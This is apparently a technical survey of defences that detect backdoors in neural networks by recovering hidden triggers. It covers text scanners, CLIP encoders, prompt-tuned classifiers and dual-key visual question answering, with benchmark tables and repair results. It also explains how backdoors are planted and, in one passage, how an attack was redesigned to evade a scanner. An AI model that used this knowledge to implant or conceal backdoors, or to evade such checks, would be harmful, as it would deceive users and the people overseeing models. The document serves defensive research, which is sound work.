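A search can adjust a pixel's brightness in small steps, but a small step from "truck" toward "tomato" doesn't produce a word. Many text scanners therefore relax the problem by searching over weighted mixtures of words, and try to end up with a mixture that is almost entirely one word.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, do this with a method called DBS. It gives each token in the vocabulary a score s and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

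weight of token i = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σ exp(sⱼ/T)

The temperature T controls how evenly the weights are spread. With three tokens scoring 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At a temperature of 0.2, the highest-scoring token gets a weight of 0.993. A high temperature makes the search easier, but the result may be a mixture of tokens that doesn't correspond to any real text. A low temperature gives real words, but the search can get stuck on one that doesn't work. DBS lowers the temperature gradually and raises it again if the search gets stuck.

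Reese and colleagues explain that PICCOLO, another scanner for text, finds words likely to be part of a trigger and then checks whether the model reacts unusually strongly to any of them. It doesn't need to recover the whole trigger, which helps when the trigger is a phrase of unknown length. Its AUC was about 0.9 on a collection of 3,839 models.

Other methods search over real tokens from the start. For each possible target, *CSO-LLM* (2026) tries every token alone, keeps the best few, extends each by one token, and repeats until a longer trigger brings little improvement. Every candidate is something a user could type, but the search may miss a phrase whose words have little effect on their own.

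### Triggers that aren't patches

A photo filter or a slight warp changes nearly every pixel, so a scanner that measures a trigger by counting changed pixels will measure it as very large even when a person can barely see it. *Pick your Poison* (2023) gives the example of triggers that resemble natural reflections. The altered images look close to the originals, but the triggers have such a large L1 norm that Neural Cleanse can reconstruct one and still not flag it.

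Cheng and colleagues measured the effect by running Neural Cleanse on sets of 20 backdoored and 20 clean models, where guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50. Its accuracy was 0.88 for patches that worked on every class, but only 0.65 for WaNet's warping and 0.55 and 0.45 for two photo filters.

Whether a trigger counts as small depends on how the change to the image is measured. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) matches each type of trigger with a suitable measure. Patches change few pixels. Warping and faint noise change many pixels but have a small L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of squared changes. Blended images and reflections limit the largest change to any pixel. Filters make large changes to pixels, so it is more useful to compare the features that a network extracts from the image before and after filtering.

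FeatureRE, from *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* by Wang, Mei and colleagues, looks for the backdoor in those features. It relies on the observation that the features of triggered inputs lie on a shared hyperplane, the many-dimensional equivalent of a flat surface. Suppose a network describes pictures with three features and the trigger always sets the third to 5. With the trigger added, a ship might become (1, 2, 5) and a frog (4, 0, 5). The first two features still vary with the picture, but both points lie on the same plane, and the classifier has learned to classify everything on that plane as a truck. FeatureRE searches for a change to the input that produces this pattern, even if the change alters every pixel. Reese and colleagues give its detection accuracy as 93%.

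Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, keep the mask and pattern but let the scanner choose where to apply them. The stamped picture becomes

x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m)·φ(x) + m·t)

where φ converts the picture into another representation, t is the pattern in that representation, and φ⁻¹ converts the result back. If φ leaves the picture unchanged, this is the formula from Neural Cleanse. Otherwise, a change that affects every pixel may become a small one in the new representation. UNICORN learns φ and its inverse with two neural networks while it searches for the mask and pattern.

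This freedom makes it easier to find changes that have nothing to do with a backdoor, so UNICORN adds several restrictions. The mask can cover only about 10% of the new representation, which is another form of the sparsity assumption. Converting a picture to this representation and back must leave it nearly unchanged, and the stamped picture must still resemble the original. The trigger must also control a small group of the network's internal activations that decide the label regardless of what the rest of the picture shows. Dropping this last restriction reduced the average success rate of the recovered triggers from 94.25% to 64.56%.

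The next table shows how often recovered triggers worked on backdoored CIFAR-10 classifiers.

| Attacker's trigger | Neural Cleanse | UNICORN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patch | 92.40% | 99.61% |
| Photo filter (three tested) | 63.63–73.93% | 94.57–97.50% |
| Warping (WaNet) | 61.90% | 99.95% |
| Coarser colour values (BppAttack) | 55.83% | 99.33% |

UNICORN did better on every type of trigger, with the largest gains on triggers that aren't patches. But these percentages measure how often the recovered trigger works, not how accurately the method identifies backdoored models. They can't be read like an AUC, because a flexible search might also find effective triggers in clean models.

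Wang and colleagues also tried UNICORN on encoders backdoored with BadEncoder. An encoder doesn't output labels that the search could target, so they used one reference picture from each target class and searched for a trigger that moved other pictures' embeddings close to the reference picture's. They then tested the recovered triggers on classifiers for STL10.

| Target | ASR, attacker's trigger | ASR, recovered trigger |
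| --- | --- | --- |
| Airplane | 98.92% | 99.92% |
| Truck | 99.81% | 99.75% |
| Horse | 94.88% | 91.35% |

The recovered triggers worked almost as well as the originals, and the one shown in the paper appeared in the same corner of the picture. This is good evidence that inversion can work on an encoder when the defender knows what to aim for. However, the experimenters chose reference pictures from the same classes as the attacker, which a real defender may not be able to do. They also didn't test clean encoders, so we don't know how often the method raises a false alarm.

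### Results from the TrojAI programme

The largest collection of results comes from TrojAI. In the programme's final report, from January 2026, Reese and colleagues call inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially as models grew larger. The main competing approach was weight analysis, which looks for unusual patterns in a model's weights without running it.

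Their table of inversion results has 30 entries from three teams across 17 rounds, with AUCs from 0.61 to 1.00. Grouped by task, they look like this:

| Task | Rounds | Best AUC in each round | Lowest AUC listed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image classification | 5 | 0.86–0.93 | 0.61 |
| Text | 5 | 0.92–0.95 | 0.75 |
| Object detection | 2 | 0.93–0.96 | 0.93 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
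| Cybersecurity | 2 | 0.71–0.99 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Detection accuracy depended heavily on the method. In one round of image classification, the three teams scored AUCs of 0.61, 0.90 and 0.93 on the same task. The best teams did consistently well on images and text, but a detector with an AUC of 0.93 still rates the clean model as more likely to have a backdoor in about one of every fourteen pairs of a clean and a backdoored model.

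The perfect scores in the table are weaker evidence for trigger inversion than they seem. For reinforcement learning, where a model learns to act by trial and error, the detector that Reese and colleagues describe measures how changes in what the model observes affect its decisions, without explicitly reconstructing a trigger. For language models, one team looked for unusually strong memorisation, and another used BAIT, which searches for the attacker's target text instead of the trigger.

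BAIT relies on a backdoored model's tendency to continue a fixed target response without the trigger once it has begun one, such as the refusals described earlier. BAIT tries different first tokens after ordinary prompts and looks for a continuation that stays unusually likely. Across 125 language models, its average AUC was 0.98. Five methods adapted to search for the trigger and target together averaged only 0.61, so the trigger was apparently harder to search for than the target.

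Teams in the competition also had information that someone scanning a model from the internet would not have. Before each round, they received a large set of example models with the backdoored ones identified. Cheng and colleagues note that they also knew details such as the types of trigger and the range of sizes.

None of the listed rounds covers self-supervised encoders or visual question answering, and the question-answering round used only text. High scores on image classifiers and language models are encouraging, but they aren't direct evidence for encoders or visual question answering, because an encoder has no labels to search through and a dual-key backdoor has two triggers to find.

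## How can an encoder be scanned when there are no labels?

Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger for each label, but an encoder has no labels. A defender could instead train a classifier on the encoder and scan the classifier. Feng and colleagues tried this with an encoder whose backdoor targeted a picture of the digit "one" from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. They trained three classifiers on the encoder and scanned each with Neural Cleanse and ABS, which looks for neurons that can push pictures towards one label. Neural Cleanse reports a backdoor when its anomaly index exceeds 2, and ABS does so when its reconstructed trigger works more than 88% of the time.

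| Classifier's task | Includes the target? | Neural Cleanse index | Success of ABS's trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| House numbers (SVHN) | Yes | 2.18 | 100% |
| Objects (STL-10) | No | 1.23 | 44% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | No | 1.49 | 36% |

Both tools found the backdoor only when the classifier's task included the target. This is a little surprising, because the other two classifiers also have to give some label to the region where triggered pictures gather. Feng and colleagues don't test why the scanners miss the backdoor in those two. Perhaps the region lies near the boundary between several classes, so no single label gets most of the triggered pictures.

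Neural Cleanse can also miss a backdoor when the downstream task includes the target class. In *SSL-Cleanse*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2023) used SSL-Backdoor to plant a backdoor for "airplane" in an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10. Neural Cleanse's index was 2.05 for a CIFAR-10 classifier, just above the detection threshold of 2, but only 1.42 for an STL-10 classifier, although STL-10 also includes airplanes. For an encoder backdoored with CTRL, the index was below 2 on every task. These are single examples, but even the two successes only just passed the threshold.

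The approach is also slow. Feng and colleagues took about an hour to train a classifier for house numbers, and a defender who doesn't know the target would have to repeat this for many tasks, with labelled data for each. Another approach is to train a detector on example encoders. One such method, MNTD, needs 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored encoders. Feng and colleagues report that creating a backdoored encoder takes 48 hours. At that rate, creating all 4,096 would take more than 22 years of machine time.

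### Searching without a target

Feng and colleagues' scanner, DECREE, examines the encoder directly. A backdoored encoder gives similar embeddings to all pictures that contain the trigger, so DECREE searches for the smallest trigger that makes different pictures' embeddings nearly identical. It doesn't have to choose a target, because the embeddings can cluster anywhere.

DECREE represents the trigger as a mask m and a pattern, combined as in Neural Cleanse, so the pattern completely replaces a pixel where the mask is 1. Feng and colleagues print the formula the other way round, with 1 meaning that the pixel stays. They presumably meant 1 to mean replaced, because their search minimises the mask, which under the printed convention would favour replacing the whole picture.

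DECREE stamps the trigger on a batch of N pictures, passes the stamped pictures x′ through the encoder E, and averages the cosine similarity over all pairs:

similarity = (1/N²) Σₚ Σ_q cos(E(x′ₚ), E(x′_q))

It then minimises ‖m‖₁, the sum of the mask values, while keeping this average similarity above 0.99. The average includes each picture's similarity with itself, which is always 1, but in a batch of 128 the other pairs must still average almost 0.99.

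This condition is hard to meet. In the earlier table of similarities, even the attacker's own trigger barely met it on the backdoored encoder and fell far short of it on the clean one.

A large enough trigger works on a clean model too, so DECREE, like Neural Cleanse, treats a small trigger as evidence of a backdoor. Neural Cleanse compares the sizes of the triggers it finds for a model's different labels, but DECREE finds only one trigger per encoder, so it has to compare that trigger's size with a fixed threshold that works for different encoders and picture sizes.

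For this, DECREE divides the mask's L1 norm by the largest L1 norm that an input picture could have, and flags the encoder if the ratio is below 0.1. A colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, each between 0 and 1, so its largest possible norm is 3,072. For encoders with a white 10 × 10 square as their trigger, the recovered masks had an average norm of 113.99. The ratio is

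113.99 / 3,072 ≈ 0.037

which is below 0.1, so DECREE flags an encoder with this result.

A mask norm of 113.99 is equivalent to fully replacing about 11% of the 1,024 pixels, close to the 9.8% that the real square covered. The ratio is only 0.037 because the mask has one value per pixel, while the divisor counts three colour values per pixel. The threshold of 0.1 therefore corresponds to about 30% of the picture. Feng and colleagues argue that an attacker wouldn't use a trigger covering more than 20% because people would notice it, so the threshold leaves some room above that.

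For white squares, DECREE found triggers with ratios well below the threshold, from 0.012 for a 5 × 5 square to 0.049 for a 14 × 14 one. Moving the square made little difference. Green and purple squares gave ratios of about 0.08, much closer to the threshold.

### How well DECREE works

Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 444 image encoders, 333 of which had backdoors. The target was an image for some backdoors and a set of captions for others.

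| Pretraining data | Target | Backdoored encoders found | Clean encoders flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | Image | 225 of 225 | 2 of 75 |
| ImageNet | Image | 36 of 36 | 0 of 12 |
| CLIP's image-caption pairs | Image | 36 of 36 | 0 of 12 |
| CLIP's image-caption pairs | Captions | 33 of 36 | 0 of 12 |
| Total | | 330 of 333 | 2 of 111 |

The AUC was 0.998. All three misses targeted captions about the digit "one". Feng and colleagues attribute them to the looser grouping that caption targets produce. A slightly higher threshold would have separated this group from the clean encoders, but a defender wouldn't know in advance to raise it.

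The false-alarm rate for large encoders is uncertain. Only 36 of the clean encoders used ImageNet or CLIP data, and finding no false alarms among them is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 8%.

DECREE took 15 to 20 seconds per encoder to scan ten small backdoored encoders. Neural Cleanse has to search every label, so it took 5 to 10 minutes on classifiers built from the same encoders, in addition to the hour of training.

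The defender needs the encoder's weights and some unlabelled pictures. Most tests used 1,000 pictures, but using 50 only changed the ratio from 0.037 to 0.034. The pictures don't have to come from the pretraining data. DECREE still separated clean from backdoored CIFAR-10 encoders when it searched with pictures from STL-10. The CLIP tests also didn't use the original training data, which OpenAI hasn't released.

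These results apply to strong attacks with patch triggers that work on pictures of any class. Feng and colleagues included only image-target backdoors with an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 99% and caption-target backdoors with a backdoor z-score above 2.5. They also reconstructed the caption attack themselves. According to the project's code page, they fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder on triggered pictures because Carlini and Terzis hadn't released their code. DECREE doesn't search for triggers made of words. It also missed SSL-Backdoor and CTRL, failures that a later section examines.

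### Using clusters as labels

Zheng and colleagues designed SSL-Cleanse to find these two attacks. It uses the encoder to sort unlabelled pictures into clusters, then treats each cluster as a label. It can then compare several triggers from the same encoder and look for an unusually small one, as Neural Cleanse does, so it needs no fixed threshold on trigger size.

The scanner first has to decide how many clusters to use. It tries different numbers and gives each picture a silhouette score,

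s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the picture's average distance from others in its cluster and b is its average distance from pictures in the nearest other cluster. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, the score is 0.6, which means that the picture fits its cluster fairly well. SSL-Cleanse plots the average score against the number of clusters and looks for the point where the curve bends most. On an encoder trained on 100 ImageNet classes, noise in the curve led to an estimate of only 20 clusters. Averaging neighbouring points gave the correct 100 and raised detection accuracy by 30 percentage points, to 80%.

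For each cluster, SSL-Cleanse searches for a trigger that moves pictures from other clusters towards it. It minimises

loss = −cos(f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ′)) + λ × size

where xᵢ is a picture from the cluster, xⱼ′ is a stamped picture from another cluster, and f is the encoder. It runs the search twice, since patches and faint changes are small in different ways. The first run measures size by the sum of the mask values, to find patches like SSL-Backdoor's. The second measures it by the sum of the mask values multiplied by the pattern, to find faint changes over the whole picture like CTRL's. The scanner then flags the encoder if either measure is unusually small for one cluster, with an anomaly index above 2.

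The test used 1,200 encoders, half of them backdoored, trained with three self-supervised methods on CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Attack | Backdoored encoders found | Clean encoders flagged | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SSL-Backdoor | 207 of 300 | 36 of 300 | 78.5% |
| CTRL | 243 of 300 | 38 of 300 | 84.2% |
| Both | 450 of 600 | 74 of 600 | 81.3% |

This is a clear improvement on DECREE, which Zheng and colleagues report is about 50% accurate on such attacks, no better than guessing. But SSL-Cleanse still missed a quarter of the backdoored encoders and flagged about one in eight clean ones.

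It also needs more data and time than DECREE. The main experiments used 10% of the training pictures, and scanning an encoder for the ImageNet subset took about 20 minutes. With 5% of the pictures, accuracy in one CIFAR-10 experiment fell from 80% to 71%. The test pictures came from datasets with a known number of distinct classes. An encoder trained on miscellaneous web pictures may not form such clear clusters, and a scanner that merges the target with other classes could miss the trigger.

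### Searching captions and comparing models

CLIP embeds images and text in the same space, so a scanner can search for a target text instead of a target label. *SEER* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2024) searches for an image trigger and the attacker's target text together. It uses no training data and doesn't need to know the downstream task, and its reported detection rate is above 92%.

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Lie Detector*, assume that a customer has paid two independent providers to train a model for the same task. Their scanner searches for a small mask and pattern that make the two models' internal features differ as much as possible. It measures how similar the features are with centred kernel alignment, or CKA:

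CKA = tr(K₁K₂) / (‖K₁‖ ‖K₂‖)

For each model, K is a table showing how similar the model's features are for every pair of pictures, after subtracting averages. The formula computes the cosine similarity of the two tables. It compares relationships between pictures instead of individual features, so the two models can have different architectures.

This search can also find weaknesses in clean models, so Lie Detector adds a second test. It fine-tunes each model on clean data and measures how often the recovered trigger works before and after. If the success rate falls by more than 20 percentage points, the scanner reports a backdoor. On CIFAR-10 classifiers and several larger models, this test reduced the false alarm rate from 10–30% to zero.

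But the test assumes that clean fine-tuning weakens backdoors, and in the *CleanCLIP* experiments ordinary fine-tuning left most of them almost intact. If a recovered trigger survived fine-tuning equally well, Lie Detector would classify the model as clean, so the test is more likely to miss more durable backdoors.

Wang and colleagues compared their scanner with DECREE and SEER on CLIP models. The next table shows the share of backdoored models each scanner found, with its false-alarm rate in brackets. The ranges cover two datasets.

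| Attack | DECREE | SEER | Lie Detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patch | 72.5–87% (10–20%) | 95–100% (0%) | 95–100% (0%) |
| Overlay on the whole picture | 75–82.5% (15–25%) | 90–97.5% (0–5%) | 92.5–97.5% (0%) |
| BadCLIP | 45–60% (20–30%) | 87.5–90% (0–10%) | 90–95% (5%) |

DECREE did much worse here than in its original evaluation, even on patches. Different attacks may explain part of the drop, since Feng and colleagues had selected backdoors that worked almost perfectly. The gap between SEER and Lie Detector is too small to mean much, because the comparison used only ten clean and ten backdoored models per attack and comes from the paper that introduced Lie Detector.

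AMDET scans the text encoder, which DECREE and SSL-Cleanse don't examine. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Assimilation Matters* that a trigger word makes the representations of all the tokens in a sentence unusually similar. Tokens in a clean encoder mostly draw on the marker at the start of the sentence, but in a backdoored encoder they draw on the trigger instead, so the trigger's meaning dominates the representation of the whole sentence.

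To find such a trigger, AMDET inserts a list of numbers where a word's embedding would go and gradually adjusts them. The numbers don't have to correspond to a real word, so AMDET avoids the difficulty of searching over text. Each adjustment aims to make the tokens' representations alike, move the sentence's meaning away from the original, and produce a result that differs from that of an "anchor" model. The anchor is an official or earlier version of the encoder that the defender assumes is clean. When Wang and colleagues removed the anchor, AMDET found no backdoored models.

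Even OpenAI's official CLIP has an input that passes the first part of this test, making its text encoder produce nearly the same output for different sentences. AMDET treats this as a natural Trojan rather than tampering. To tell the two apart, it changes the recovered numbers slightly and examines how the loss responds. The loss tends to form a smooth bowl around a planted backdoor but is irregular around a natural one.

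AMDET scanned 3,600 text encoders, half of them backdoored, and found 89% of the backdoored ones, taking about five and a half minutes per model. On the original CLIP architecture, about 12% to 13% of its alarms were false, so distinguishing natural Trojans from planted ones remains difficult. On SigLIP, a similar model, it had no false alarms but missed about a fifth of the backdoors.

### When the encoders are intact

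A classifier built from CLIP can have a backdoor even if both encoders are official, unmodified copies. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) studies models adapted by prompt tuning, which leaves the encoders frozen and changes the text that accompanies each class name. In the version it scans, a small network called a meta-net takes each picture and produces vectors that replace words such as "a photo of a". The text encoder combines these vectors with each class name, and classification works as in the zero-shot case.

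A provider who does this tuning can hide a backdoor in the meta-net. The trigger barely changes the picture's embedding, but the meta-net turns this into a large shift in the class texts, so the target's text becomes the closest match. A scanner that examines only the encoders won't find any altered weights.

CLIP-Inspector therefore scans the finished classifier, whose class names can serve as labels. For each class c, it searches for a change δ that it can add to every picture to maximise the average margin:

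margin = score of c − highest score of any other class

If a picture's similarity is 0.24 to class c and 0.27 to c's strongest rival, the margin is −0.03, and the search tries to make it positive. The search can change every pixel, but by no more than 4/255, or about 1.6% of the brightness range. This replaces the assumption that the trigger is sparse with the assumption that it is faint, which suits attacks that spread small changes over a whole picture.

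The search uses 1,000 unlabelled pictures unrelated to the classes and takes 32 steps per class. CLIP-Inspector then records how often the recovered trigger works on other pictures and how low the average loss (the negative of the margin) was during the search. It combines them in an anomaly score:

S = z(success) − z(loss)

where each z is the number of standard deviations from the average over the classes. A backdoored class should have high success and low loss, so both terms raise its score. The scanner standardises the scores again and flags the model if the highest exceeds 2.

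Jindal and colleagues trained one clean model and four backdoored ones on each of ten datasets. CLIP-Inspector classified 47 of the 50 correctly, finding 38 of the 40 backdoored models and wrongly flagging one of the ten clean ones. It identified the right target class in 37 cases. Its AUC was 0.973, compared with 0.495 for Neural Cleanse and 0.687 for Pixel Backdoor, the pixel-based search that introduced DualTanh.

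Neural Cleanse failed because it could find a trigger for almost any class. On models trained to recognise everyday objects, its trigger for the class under attack worked more than 99% of the time, whether or not the model had a backdoor. CLIP-Inspector's trigger for the same class worked on 7.5% of pictures in the clean model and on 73% to 99% in the backdoored ones. Strictly limiting how much the trigger can change a picture and keeping the search short seem to help, because they make it harder for the scanner to create a trigger that isn't already in the model.

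The three errors came from datasets of aircraft models, textures and satellite images, where even the clean classifiers were only 32% to 50% accurate on classes left out of the tuning. When classes are hard to tell apart, an unusual one is harder to identify. The threshold of 2 may also need adjusting. If the scores of 50 classes followed a normal distribution, the highest would exceed 2 in about two clean models out of three. The observed false-alarm rate was lower, but ten clean models are too few to estimate the rate well. Jindal and colleagues recommend calibrating the threshold on known models where possible.

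Jindal and colleagues also gave CLIP-Inspector a list of 50 candidate classes that always included the target. Scanning these took less than an hour on a powerful graphics processor. A defender who had to check all 1,000 ImageNet classes might need up to 20 hours at the same speed. When they redesigned one attack to evade the scanner, the attack's average success rate fell from about 99% to 64%, and CLIP-Inspector still found eight of the ten backdoors.

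In a small test beyond prompt tuning, CLIP-Inspector also detected three backdoors in CLIP's image encoder, triggered by noise, a triangle and written text. Feng and colleagues had considered label-based scanners inapplicable to zero-shot classification because it has no trained classifier to scan. These results suggest that a list of class names can be enough for such a scan, provided it includes the target class.

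### What the defender has to supply

All of these scanners need the model's weights, so they can't examine a model available only through an online service. Their other requirements differ.

| Scanner | What it scans | Data used in the tests | Other requirement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DECREE | Image encoder | 50–1,000 unlabelled pictures | None |
| SSL-Cleanse | Image encoder | 5–10% of the training pictures, without labels | Pictures that form clear clusters |
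| Lie Detector | CLIP and other models | About 1,000 pictures, plus 10% of the clean training data for fine-tuning | A second provider's model |
| AMDET | Text encoder | 4,000 sentences | A related model assumed to be clean |
| CLIP-Inspector | Finished CLIP classifier | 1,000 unlabelled pictures | A list of possible target classes |

DECREE is the easiest to use on an encoder from an unknown source, but it makes strong assumptions about the attack. AMDET is practical when someone has altered a well-known model and the official version is still available, though it can't show that the official version is clean. Lie Detector requires the customer to pay for the same training twice. That may be reasonable for an important system, but the method is of little use to someone downloading a free model.

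### Using the recovered trigger for repair

A recovered trigger can also help remove the backdoor, even if it doesn't look like the attacker's. SSL-Cleanse stamps the recovered trigger on images and trains a copy of the encoder to give each stamped image the embedding that the original encoder gives the unstamped one, so the copy learns to ignore the trigger. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, the attack success rate fell from between 32% and 82% to below 2%, and accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

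Jindal and colleagues instead fine-tuned their classifiers on correctly labeled pictures containing the recovered trigger. They also tried other kinds of fine-tuning to check whether the trigger caused the improvement.

| Fine-tuning pictures | ASR before | ASR after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 84.4% | 64.6% |
| With a random change | 84.4% | 52.7% |
| With a trigger recovered for the wrong class | 84.4% | 47.0% |
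| With the trigger recovered for the suspected target | 84.4% | 6.1% |

Accuracy stayed between 80% and 82% in every case. The large difference between the last two rows is good evidence that CLIP-Inspector found something close to the backdoor's real trigger. It also shows that repair depends on identifying the right target.

*InverTune* (2025) proposes a more selective repair for CLIP. It first has to estimate the backdoor's target, by adding an adversarial patch to images and taking the most common prediction. It then recovers a trigger, finds the layers and neurons that respond most strongly to that trigger, and fine-tunes only those neurons to avoid disturbing the match between images and text.

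*GARD* (2026) tests this step on BadCLIP, the attack that had partly survived CleanCLIP. With the original local trigger, InverTune correctly identified the target as "banana", which accounted for 76% of predictions. With a trigger spread over the whole picture, the backdoor still had an ASR of 93.8%, but InverTune wrongly identified the target as "screen", which accounted for almost as many predictions (73%). A comparison using different target labels showed that this mistake was the main reason the repair failed.

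## How can a scanner find a trigger split between image and question?

The scanners for encoders look for a whole trigger in either the picture or the text, but a dual-key backdoor has half of its trigger in each. A scanner that changes only pictures has to find a patch that produces the target answer even when the question lacks the trigger word. The attacker has trained the model not to give the target answer in that case, by including examples that pair a single key with the correct answer.

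A toy model illustrates how that training affects the search. Let p measure how closely the picture matches the attacker's patch and q how closely the question matches the attacker's word, both from 0 to 1. Suppose the backdoor adds 6pq to the target answer's score. Trigger inversion follows the gradient, which is 6q for p. If the scanner doesn't change the questions, q is 0, so the gradient is also 0 and can't guide the search towards the patch.

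If the scanner can change both values, starting from p = q = 0.1, both gradients start at 0.6. With a step size of 0.1, both values rise to 0.16, which raises the gradients to 0.96. Progress on either half of the trigger therefore makes the other half easier to find, and after five steps both values are about 1.

Real models don't always require both keys. Some of the dual-key models that Walmer and colleagues built responded to the trigger word alone, so a search over just one input might pick up a signal. That signal is weaker when the attacker has trained the model better to require both keys.

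### Searching for both halves together

Sur, Sikka and colleagues (2023) describe in *TIJO* what they believe is the first scanner for multimodal models. Like Walmer and colleagues, they assume an attacker who can tamper with the second network but not with the object detector. The scanner needs the second network's weights and a few clean pictures with questions.

1. Choose one answer from the model's fixed list, such as "wallet", as the possible target.
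2. Put a starting word in front of every question, and add a list of random numbers to the detector's output for every picture.
3. Measure the loss, which is low when the model gives the chosen answer a high probability. Calculate how changes to the word and the numbers would affect it.
4. Replace the word with a better one and adjust the numbers. Repeat steps 3 and 4 up to 15 times.
5. Do the same for every other answer on the list, and keep the lowest loss.
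6. Give that loss to a small classifier, trained on models known to be clean or backdoored, which decides whether the model is suspect.

The numbers in step 4 can change gradually, but the word can't. TIJO chooses the next word by estimating how much each candidate would change the loss:

estimated change = (e_new − e_old)·g

Here e_old and e_new are the embeddings of the current and candidate words, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the current word's embedding. If the current word has the embedding (1, 0) and the gradient is (2, −1), a candidate at (0, 1) differs from the current word by (−1, 1), so the estimated change in loss is −2 − 1 = −3. A candidate at (1, 2) gives −2, and one at (2, 0) gives +2. TIJO would pick the first because its estimate is the lowest. The estimate is rough because the loss doesn't change in a straight line between two words, but it lets the scanner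 compare the whole vocabulary without running the model once per word.

TIJO has a real word at every step, whereas DBS, the text scanner that searches over mixtures of words, has to turn its mixture into a real word by the end of the search. Sur and colleagues found that TIJO converged within 10 to 15 steps, while DBS needed 80 to 100, with each step taking about as long in both methods.

### Why the search avoids pixels

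Sur and colleagues tried to find the image half of the trigger by adjusting a patch on the picture, as Neural Cleanse does, but the detector prevented this from working. The search has to start with a meaningless patch, which the detector may leave out of its 36 regions. Changing the patch's colours then hardly affects the answer, so the scanner can't determine which changes would help.

They then forced the detector to include a region around the patch. This also failed, because the detector may preserve little information about a random patch even when a region covers it. The gradient from the answer shrank almost to zero before it reached the pixels. An attacker's task is easier because they can tune the patch to the detector before training the backdoor.

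TIJO therefore changes the detector's output instead of the picture. It adds the same adjustable list of numbers, f, to the lists v₁ to v₃₆ that the detector produces for the 36 regions, so the second network receives v₁ + f to v₃₆ + f. The gradient now has to pass only through the second network, where the backdoor is.

### How well the joint search works

Sur and colleagues tested TIJO on TrojVQA, the collection of question-answering models from Walmer and colleagues. They also tested versions of TIJO that search only the image or only the question, along with several older methods. One of these, TABOR, adds restrictions to the search in Neural Cleanse. The table gives the AUC for each kind of backdoor. "Both patches" combines the dual-key models that use plain patches with those that use tuned patches.

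| Method | What it changes | Dual-key, both patches | Dual-key, plain patch | Dual-key, tuned patch | Word only | Plain patch only | Tuned patch only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight analysis | Nothing | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| DBS | Words | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.89 | – | – |
| Neural Cleanse | Pixels | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.50 | – | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| TABOR | Pixels | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.52 | – | 0.98 | 0.99 |
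| TIJO, words | Words | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| TIJO, features | Detector output | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| TIJO, joint | Both | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

The words-only version of TIJO scored 0.39 on models whose only trigger was a plain patch, which is expected, since those models have no trigger word to find.

The fairest evidence that one-sided searches fail on split triggers comes from methods that do well when the whole trigger is on the side they search. TABOR scored 0.98 and 0.99 when a patch was the whole trigger, but 0.48 when a patch was half of it. DBS similarly fell from 0.89 to 0.48. Neural Cleanse's result is less informative because it did poorly even on the plain patches it was designed to find.

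Any explanation of why pixel search fails also has to account for TABOR, which searches pixels through the same kind of detector and did almost as well as TIJO on picture-only backdoors. TABOR's mask could cover the whole picture, so perhaps the detector couldn't miss the trigger when choosing its 36 regions, as it could miss a small patch. A joint search that combined TABOR's pixel search with a word search might therefore work, but Sur and colleagues don't report trying one.

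Searching only the detector's output did better on dual-key models (0.67) than searching only words (0.46). This is surprising because these models respond to the word alone more often than to the patch alone. Sur and colleagues trace the difference to four of the ten network designs, where searching the detector's output partly separated backdoored models from clean ones. They suggest that those designs are poorly suited to dual-key backdoors. Another possible reason is that the scanner can add any numbers to the detector's output, including ones that no real patch would produce, which may partly make up for the missing word.

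Backdoors with tuned patches were harder to detect than those with plain ones (a score of 0.86 against 0.97). This fits the earlier finding that models trained with tuned patches depend more strictly on both keys. The score for tuned patches is less certain, because it varied by about 0.10 between the parts of the collection used for testing.

### What the scanner should change and measure

TIJO changes all 36 of the detector's regions when it searches for a trigger, even though a real patch affects only the regions that overlap it. When TIJO changed only the highest-scoring region, its AUC on dual-key models fell from 0.92 to 0.72. Sur and colleagues think that changing all 36 gives the search a better chance of finding the trigger. A change to a single region may also have little influence when the question concerns another part of the picture.

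The choice of measure mattered even more. Scoring models by how often the recovered trigger produces the chosen answer gave AUCs of 0.90 to 0.94 for one-sided searches on one-sided backdoors. For the joint search on dual-key models, the AUC was 0.53, barely better than guessing, because a scanner that can change both the question and the detector's output can also find combinations that switch the answers of clean models.

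The loss still separated the models because it also depends on the probability each model gives the target answer. Suppose a recovered trigger makes "wallet" the most probable answer to every question in two models, so the success rate is 100% in both. If the first model gives "wallet" a probability of 0.4, its loss is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92, while a probability of 0.99 in the second gives a loss of about 0.01. But some clean models also reached a loss near zero, which suggests that they have natural Trojans.

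Penalising large triggers didn't help, although that penalty is central to Neural Cleanse and DECREE. Sur and colleagues tried penalising the L2 norm of f, the list of numbers added to each region, but left the penalty out. On dual-key models, the AUC stayed at 0.91 to 0.92 whatever the penalty's strength. On models with only a plain patch, the AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.91 with a weak penalty and 0.89 with a stronger one.

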